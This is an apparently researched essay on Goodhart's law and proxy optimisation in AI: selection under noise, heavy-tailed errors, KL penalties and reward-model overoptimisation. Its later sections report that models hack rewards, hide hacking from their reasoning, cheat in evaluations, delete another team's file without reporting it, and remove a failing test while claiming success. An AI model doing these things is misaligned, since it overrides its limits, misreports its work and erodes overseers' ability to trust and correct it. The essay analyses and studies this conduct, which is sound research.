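Neth replies by working out how much each condition requires. Compactness still holds after a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the S-shaped curve shows that it can fail when we keep only the order of states. Actual Balance needs only an order from worse to better, and that order may have gaps. Minimal Balance needs even less, since it depends only on which feasible states are best. The two proxy losses need more, because a difference between two utilities means little without a scale. So people can know that optimisation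 made things worse without knowing how much worse.

This reply answers someone who doubts that value can be expressed in numbers. It is less effective against someone who thinks people have conflicting values, since Neth assumes that the problem of comparing different people's well-being is already solved. But the argument can be extended. When the proxy is at its maximum, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If each person cares enough about at least one of those features, each will find the result worse than the present, even if they disagree about which feature matters most. When some people would welcome the trade, as a platform's shareholders might, whether the result is harmful depends on whose interests are considered.

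The essay *Goodhart: Endgame* drops true values and reinterprets the usual arguments as showing how different sets of inferred values diverge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still holds under this reinterpretation, because its proof never uses the true utility. The essay also points out dangers that are easy to miss if we imagine a fixed target, such as an AI system that models people in a way they would disapprove of.

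### What the remedies assume

Adding the missing features to a metric can still lead to a bad outcome if the metric weighs them differently from how people do. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every feature but weigh them differently in this way. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state where no feature can rise unless another falls, but they prove that for any state of this kind, however bad, some such proxy leads to it. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

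The proof shows that these proxies exist, but not how likely they are. The damage depends heavily on which trade-offs are possible. Suppose true utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. Under the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, optimising the proxy loses about a tenth of the best possible true utility. If the budget is x + y ≤ 5 instead, the system sets x to zero and loses half.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the system from changing any feature that the proxy omits. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the remaining features correctly. But the system has to protect many features that nobody has written down, which they acknowledge is hard.

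Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy as the world changes. The *sensitivity* of a feature is how much true utility it adds when slightly more resources go into it. In Neth's example, when x is 4 and y is 2, putting slightly more resources into y adds four times as much true utility as putting the same amount into x, so this would be a good time to switch the proxy from x to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If each new proxy also covers the most and least sensitive features, and the system leaves all other features alone, it eventually reaches the best state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. The guarantee of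 reaching the best state also relies on compactness. Still, Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. In Neth's example, stopping when the spare resources run out would turn the gain of 0.25 from (2, 2) into a gain of 2. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest similar early stopping for reinforcement learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give theoretical support for moderation. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the designer's wishes can beat the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about those wishes or the environment, if the optimisation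 is weak enough. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but a developer still has to find them.

To stop in time, people need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, and Neth points out several reasons they might not. The effects may be delayed, or something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, may be the real cause of a decline. Utility may also fall from the first step, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Outages become rarer while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and a manager who waits for the service to get worse may have no reason to stop the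 agent until the blackout happens.

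## How selecting for high scores weakens the link to the goal

A high score can overstate performance even when the metric leaves nothing out. Suppose a help desk tests several versions of an AI assistant, each on a different sample of tickets, and picks the one that solves the most problems. That version is probably worse than its count suggests, because the count is probably due partly to an easy sample.

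*Goodhart's law* is the general rule about using measures as targets. Writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone relies on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why a measure becomes unreliable or how unreliable it becomes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper offers few remedies, but each mechanism suggests one.

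### Selecting for luck

In the *regressional* case, the score is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose the help-desk company tries 1,000 versions of its assistant and tests each on its own sample of tickets. Some versions are more skilled, and some happen to get easier tickets. Let skill and luck be independent, each normally distributed (on a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the score be their sum.

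The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.58 on average. Skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each makes up half of a high score on average, and the winner's expected skill is about 2.29. If the company could see skill directly, it could pick a version with a skill of about 3.24.

The winner's expected skill of 2.29 will disappoint a manager who took its score at face value, but it is still far above the average version's 0, and no other version has a higher expected skill. Selecting from more versions raises expected skill further. With a million versions, the winner's expected score is about 6.9 and its expected skill about 3.4. The correlation between score and skill falls from 0.71 across all versions to about 0.30 among the top 1 percent, which is a Goodhart effect but does not harm customers.

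The manager can reduce the noise by testing each version on more tickets. Using four times as many halves the typical error and raises the winner's expected skill to about 2.90. Testing the winner again on fresh tickets gives an unbiased estimate of its skill but doesn't make the winner any better.

Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated, a problem decision analysts call the *optimiser's curse*. It does more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad options about nine times in ten.

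The usual remedy is a Bayesian correction. Before comparing the estimates, the decision-maker adjusts each one towards the average for such options, and adjusts noisier estimates more. In this example, the average option is worth −$5 and the true values have a standard deviation of $15. The best-looking bad option typically has an estimate of about $96, which the correction reduces to about −$3. The best-looking good option goes from $12.30 to $12, and now ranks first. However, the correction relies on knowing how much the true values vary and how noisy each estimate is. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide space of options will tend to find any flaws in those assumptions.

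### When the relationship itself changes

In the *extremal* case, optimisation leads to situations unlike those where people observed the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, and a simple formula that fits ordinary data well because the terms it leaves out are small there.

Suppose a support reply of x hundred words is worth x − 0.1x², and a company has only seen replies of up to 100 words. The simpler formula x matches the value of those replies to within 0.1. An assistant trained on the simpler formula will write longer and longer replies. At 1,000 words the formula gives a score of 10, but the reply is worth nothing. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in large models, where high reward correlates with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation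 then moves the model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The remedies are to keep the model close to familiar outputs, or to have people rate the new ones and correct the formula.

The *causal* case arises when someone acts on the score, or on something connected to it, and the action itself breaks the link. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without improving their learning. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two different tests but make each a worse predictor of the other. This can happen even when people understand the original relationship correctly. For example, someone with an accurate model of the wind can still build so many windmills that they slow it down.

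On the help desk, replies that link to a help article might have a high success rate only because common, easy problems have articles. If the company rewards the assistant for including a link, the assistant will add many more links without solving more problems. No amount of past data of this kind would fix the mistake, but the company could fix it with an experiment that includes the link in a random half of replies and compares how many problems get solved with and without it.

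*Adversarial* cases involve other people or agents with their own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. Similarly, a contractor paid per closed ticket could split each problem into three tickets.

An incentive isn't always necessary. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent who knows how the regulator will choose can arrange the options beforehand so that even an honest choice serves the agent. A vendor who knows that a company buys whichever assistant closes the most tickets might offer only versions that close many tickets but include expensive add-ons. Random audits and keeping some criteria private help. Better statistics alone won't help, because the vendor can adapt to them.

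The assistant that learned to close unsolved tickets behaves rather like the cobra breeders. Ordinary training that rewards closing tickets is enough to produce this behaviour, so it doesn't show that the assistant has goals of its own.

### Why the tails matter

The regressional example turned out well because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Of candidates at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1 in 100 reach five. A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from both skill and luck than from luck alone. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets out this reasoning and describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

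A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error will typically be around 100, while the largest goal value is still about 3.9. Among a million, they are about 1,000 and 4.9. The candidate with the highest score is now nearly always the one with the largest error. If error and goal are independent, its expected goal value is close to 0, the same as for a candidate picked at random. A help desk's metric might have such an error if a bug counted a ticket again every time the assistant reopened and closed it, because a version that happened to do this repeatedly would outscore every version that solved problems.

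Mild selection can still help in such cases. As selection gets stricter, the goal value first rises and then falls back. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that the result is never worse on average than a random choice, as long as the error is independent of the goal.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several combinations of goal and error. They call the law *weak* when optimising the score further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a *benign* category, in which the correlation disappears but the goal keeps rising. They also reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. The table uses the 2025 definitions.

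| Goal and error | Expected goal as selection gets stricter | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Both power laws, independent, error with the thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score stays informative | No Goodhart effect |
| Bounded goal, exponential error, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law error, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | Weak (strong in the 2024 paper) |
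| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

(A power law is a common kind of heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/x raised to some power.)

The fall in the fourth row occurs because, among candidates that pass a high threshold, the poor ones tend to have higher scores. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further they overshoot the threshold on average.

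El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this. Under their rule, if score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, nobody should select more strictly than roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too general. With normal errors, the highest scorer out of a million was a good choice at a correlation of 0.71. In their own example with two power laws, where the error has the thicker tail, the rule would put the start of harm at the top one in 256, but harm begins only at about the top one in 4 million. When they tried a log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, their numerical calculations showed the goal rising, falling and then rising above its first peak as selection became stricter, though they caution that these calculations may be unreliable.

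### When the error depends on the goal

Independence between the error and the goal is a strong assumption. A confusing reply is harder to rate than a clear one, so rating errors will be larger for some kinds of answer than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes, selecting strictly for high scores can make the expected value of the goal fall without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

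Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between goal and error matters less when the two are jointly normal. They prove that the goal keeps rising as selection strengthens if it varies more than the error does. A weaker condition is enough, because their formula for the expected goal is positive whenever score and goal are positively correlated before selection.

In their heavy-tailed example, the last row of the table, candidates with large errors have low goal values. Surprisingly, the expected goal value falls faster as the threshold rises if the error's tail is lighter. If the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x², doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal value to about a quarter; if it falls like 1/x³, to about an eighth. It can therefore matter more which candidates have large errors than how large the errors get.

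Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example where the goal follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every candidate. Yet the highest scores come from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because those errors vary more widely than the goal does. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value of the selected candidates returns to 0, the average for all candidates.

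A score can also mislead because the system changes the people it serves. In a simple simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a user's stated preferences drift towards whatever an algorithm has already recommended, and the score underestimates this drift. Score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of algorithms. Out of 100,000, the algorithm with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best available had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the highest-scoring algorithm can serve users badly even when score and satisfaction are highly correlated.

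### Measuring how far a model has moved

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers and training a model by reinforcement learning are different procedures, but both shift probability towards outputs that score well. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the size of this shift. If Q is the original distribution of outputs and P the new one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A policy that gives only answers from a set the original model produced 1 percent of the time has moved by log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

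In *best-of-n* sampling, a model produces n answers and a proxy picks the one with the highest score. An answer that beats a share p of the original model's answers becomes n × pⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that win gives an exact result, provided that ties never occur:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 1,000 samples, the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats. It grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n can apply only a modest amount of optimisation. In a post about its GPT-3-generation models, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats. Even at the same KL, the two methods differ, because best-of-n achieves more per nat when the total is small.

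Training from human feedback usually penalises a policy's drift from the original model in proportion to the KL divergence between them. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, because a policy can behave exactly like the original model nearly all the time and, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous error.

If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the original model produces errors above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.01 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.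 In the first two cases the policy has hardly changed, so average performance on the true goal stays about the same, provided that the true goal is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than leaving the model unchanged.

They also prove that if the true goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the goal's value rise without limit.

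Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case is realistic. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. If a model produced the highest-reward text from this search 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These reward models are small by current standards, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Earlier experiments had still found that performance on the true objective falls when developers optimise reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues' proof of safety requires the error and the goal to be independent, and they think the most likely explanation is that this condition does not hold.

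A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail failure, but capping a trading agent's rewards can leave it with no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become. The chi-squared penalty from the simulations of traffic and blood glucose would also discourage a policy that exploits a heavy tail, because the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 in both numerical examples above. A commenter on the post objected that rewards large enough to distort training should stand out as outliers. That is a good reason to log extreme rewards, but logging would not help if the model first produced the outputs that earn them after training.

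Optimising a proxy can also fail to advance the goal without such extremes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed close to zero.

### Why the true reward can fall in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues explain how true reward can fall without random noise. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates describe how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training on a proxy moves the policy's point roughly in the proxy's direction.

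Optimising a proxy is like walking across a fenced field where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east. Walking north-east at first improves both. If the walker then reaches a fence that runs east-south-east, following it still gains some ground to the north-east, so the proxy keeps rising, but each step also leads slightly south, so the true reward falls. The fence represents the limits on what any policy can do, like the resource budget that forced trade-offs between features. The smaller the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the fewer fences can cause this. Longer walks are riskier because the walker meets more fences and gains less from each step.

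To find out how often this happens, they generated small artificial environments: grids to cross, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure includes drops of any size, and small ones were the most common. Drops tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to the distant future. Since the proxies were random mixtures, the figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward would fail.

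The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training, provided the developer has an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. In the field, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.71. Following the fence gains only 0.38 per unit, so the walker should stop on reaching it.

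If the limit on the angle is correct, no true reward within it can have fallen by that point. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. But it guards against the worst case, which is usually not the real one. If the true reward had increased to the east, the walker should have kept going. The average loss from stopping early ranged from 10 percent of the true reward in the random worlds to 44 percent on the grids with a cliff. The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer underestimates the angle.

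### Do these results limit how far AI can be optimised?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's Curse". When an AI system maximises a formula meant to capture human values, the options with the highest scores are the ones whose scores are most likely to be too high. The system will therefore tend to find the formula's errors without intending to. A more capable system searches more options and can find smaller errors.

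Arbital argues that building a system to be uncertain about human values and learn about them protects people only while the uncertainty lasts. If the designers define human values as whatever human brains maximally want, the system will treat a shout of "stop!" as evidence while it knows little about brains. Once it has studied brains in detail, it may conclude that people should have heroin, and it no longer learns anything from the shouting. The entry concedes that nobody had convincingly written down the conditions for the curse, and it cites Garrabrant's observation that selection works well when score and goal are jointly normal. The later work on tails is partly an attempt to state those conditions.

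In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from that work. They argue that some discrepancy between a system's behaviour and its intended goal is certain, because training never satisfies its objective perfectly and no objective captures everything its developers intend. Whether the discrepancy becomes harmful depends on its tails, meaning how likely extreme discrepancies are. Nobody can measure these tails for a general-purpose system, because nobody can write down the true goal. The discrepancy can also grow in any of the many directions that the proxy does not constrain, so they consider harm a plausible default. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm would begin, and capable systems might resist correction. They conclude that a "principled limit" on optimisation is necessary.

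Maier and colleagues are right that a discrepancy always exists, but this doesn't show that stricter selection does harm. The example with 1,000 assistants had a discrepancy too, and stricter selection kept helping. They acknowledge that the tail results hold only for specific families of distributions. If the tails are unknowable, nobody knows which case applies, and that doesn't make the harmful one the default. Having many directions for error doesn't make it the default either, because many small independent errors add up to something close to a bell curve. A few enormous errors, or errors that are largest for bad outcomes, would make matters worse, but developers can at least look for those.

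Developers can't tell where to set the proposed limit unless they know where harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping point only by assuming a known bound on the proxy's error. Developers can also stop when the measured goal falls, unless the harm is delayed or hidden, as on the electricity grid.

Marklund and colleagues give better support for the worry in their paper on consequentialist objectives. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The theorem applies to very capable agents, and weaker optimisation can still help. Together with the tail results, it justifies a limit on how far to optimise any *fixed* proxy without new evidence about the goal. Developers can correct a proxy, check it again and then safely go further, so the theorem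 does not justify a single limit on optimising general-purpose AI.

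## Language models that score well without doing the task

The theory predicts that a score and the outcome it is meant to measure can rise together for a while and then diverge. To see whether this happens in a language model, researchers have to measure the outcome repeatedly while they optimise the score. This is very expensive with human raters, because each measurement needs many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a cheaper method, and later studies still compare their results with the paper's curves.

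### An experiment with an artificial judge

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as better. The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

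The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, then:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and both have to be estimated separately for each method. (The second formula breaks down very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

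The formulas imply that optimisation can continue well past the peak gold score before it does net harm. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Between these two points the developer is overoptimising, but the model is still better than it was before training, so this would not yet count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

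Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per answer (about 6 nats). They then tested it by running the experiment with 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results accurately.

The fall in the gold score also narrows down the cause. If the proxy had differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly, as skill did among the thousand help-desk assistants. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal, meaning that optimisation led to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

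### What delayed the fall

With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and later. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small change in β moves the peak a lot. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, after 7.4 nats. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes at about 20 nats.

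More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model, surprisingly, did not exploit the proxy faster. It started with a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating. None of their models was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they expected that the curves might not hold for models that were.

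The usual penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but it is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiment, where the same penalty left a language model only slightly better than before training.

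Collecting new comparisons during training looks more promising. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. In the example with β = 0.5, covering the distance to the old peak in four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested and which cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Still, the prediction supports correcting a proxy before optimising further.

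All these numbers measure how a smaller reward model diverges from a larger one. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and a gold model trained on their choices will reproduce the mistake. A language model that learned to exploit this would get a higher gold score while serving people worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot detect this. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case the proxy and the gold model would share errors that people don't make. If people, rather than the gold model, scored the answers, the scores could therefore start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

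### A legal model that stopped answering

One way around this is to use questions with known answers. *Better Call Reward* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the reply, and correctness didn't affect it at all. The researchers separately recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. As the proxy reward climbed, this true reward stayed close to zero, which makes the training look useless but fairly harmless. The results on 320 test questions are much worse:

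| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answer | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer in the required form | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward barely changed because right and wrong answers both disappeared, and their effects on the reward nearly cancelled out. Someone who needs an answer would care much more about the first row. The choice of "true" measure can therefore hide a failure as easily as the choice of proxy.

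The model had not clearly become worse at law. Among the roughly 35 questions it still answered, it was right 66 percent of the time, up from 56 percent before training. But on a smaller test set it answered only five questions and got one right, so neither result is strong evidence about its ability. Even before training, it was barely better than guessing.

The most likely explanation is that replies ran out of room before they reached the answer. Replies could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the answer had to come at the end. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, so replies grew until they filled the limit and the answer was often cut off. The researchers say they can't yet separate this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help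 settle which explanation is right.

*Better Call Reward* also offers a proof that abstaining is the optimal response to such a reward, but the proof assumes that a reply can have just as many citations, legal terms and words whether or not it includes an answer. Under that assumption, abstaining is only as good as answering. It earned more only when the length limit meant that including an answer left less room for the content that was rewarded. Even a small reward for answering in the required form might have changed the result.

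The proxy was also easy to exploit, because the model only had to do more of something it already did. Other flaws are harder to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to use reinforcement learning to make open models learn exploits in programming tasks. The researchers varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, but hacking emerged very slowly, if at all, unless they explicitly prompted the models to look for exploits. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. Every batch will include some longer replies by chance, but it may never include a working exploit. More capable models are more likely to find one, so this result may not hold for them.

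### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put pressure on that text. This evidence comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, so it does not describe how Google trained Gemini 4 Argon.

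Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's main figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number also grew by 26 percent. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved greatly.

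In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, the runs were small, and the count of hacks relied on features of the solutions, which are also a proxy. Still, the mechanism is familiar. Mentions of cheating were a useful sign of cheating until training put pressure on the reasoning, because a model can stop mentioning cheating more easily than it can solve the task honestly.

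### How often released models cheat

Most of the recent figures come from tests of finished models. They show how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut, but not whether training made this more common, because the testers have no earlier version to compare it with. A training curve is therefore stronger evidence that optimising a metric makes models diverge from what people want, although these figures are closer to what users encounter.

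*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each test has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the scope of the task or against the rules. A second language model searched the records of each run for such actions.

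*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often each of the five models cheated in 475 runs. The rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance could move each figure by two or three percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

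These rates include failed attempts to cheat. AISI reviews the records by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated the capability scores it publishes. It treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than capability alone.

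Asking the models was an unreliable way to detect cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said that the action was allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be misunderstanding, and its definition of cheating does not require intent to deceive. Reading the models' reasoning was not enough either, because they often wrote nothing about the action in question. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

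The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary work. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

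According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

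Cheating in one of five runs of a single scenario is enough for a rate of 0.8 percent, so the tiny difference between the two GPT-6.2 models means nothing. But an agent has to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 percent, which can't be bad luck. The much lower rates of Google's newer models suggest that developers can reduce a high rate, though the tracker doesn't show how they did it.

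Tests like these matter partly because cheating can spoil other measurements. Hamin and Edelman point out in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that developers, users and governments rely on evaluations to track what models can do. A model that looks up the solution gets credit for an ability it may not have. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. When cheating distorts the results, the selection metric fails even if nobody has trained on it.

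There is less evidence from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. About 2 percent contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2 percent contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent removed a software test that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions involve people who wanted the work done, though they are not a random sample of all users. Constantin also links AISI's findings to an AI agent's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

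### What a cheating rate depends on

The 14 percent and 1 percent cheating rates for OpenAI's models are not comparable, so they do not show that cheating fell within a few months. AISI asked models to break into systems under restrictions, while Gray Swan gave them everyday tasks, and the two count different things as cheating. No model appears in both sets of figures above. The newer models may well be more honest, but establishing this would require testing old and new models on the same tasks.

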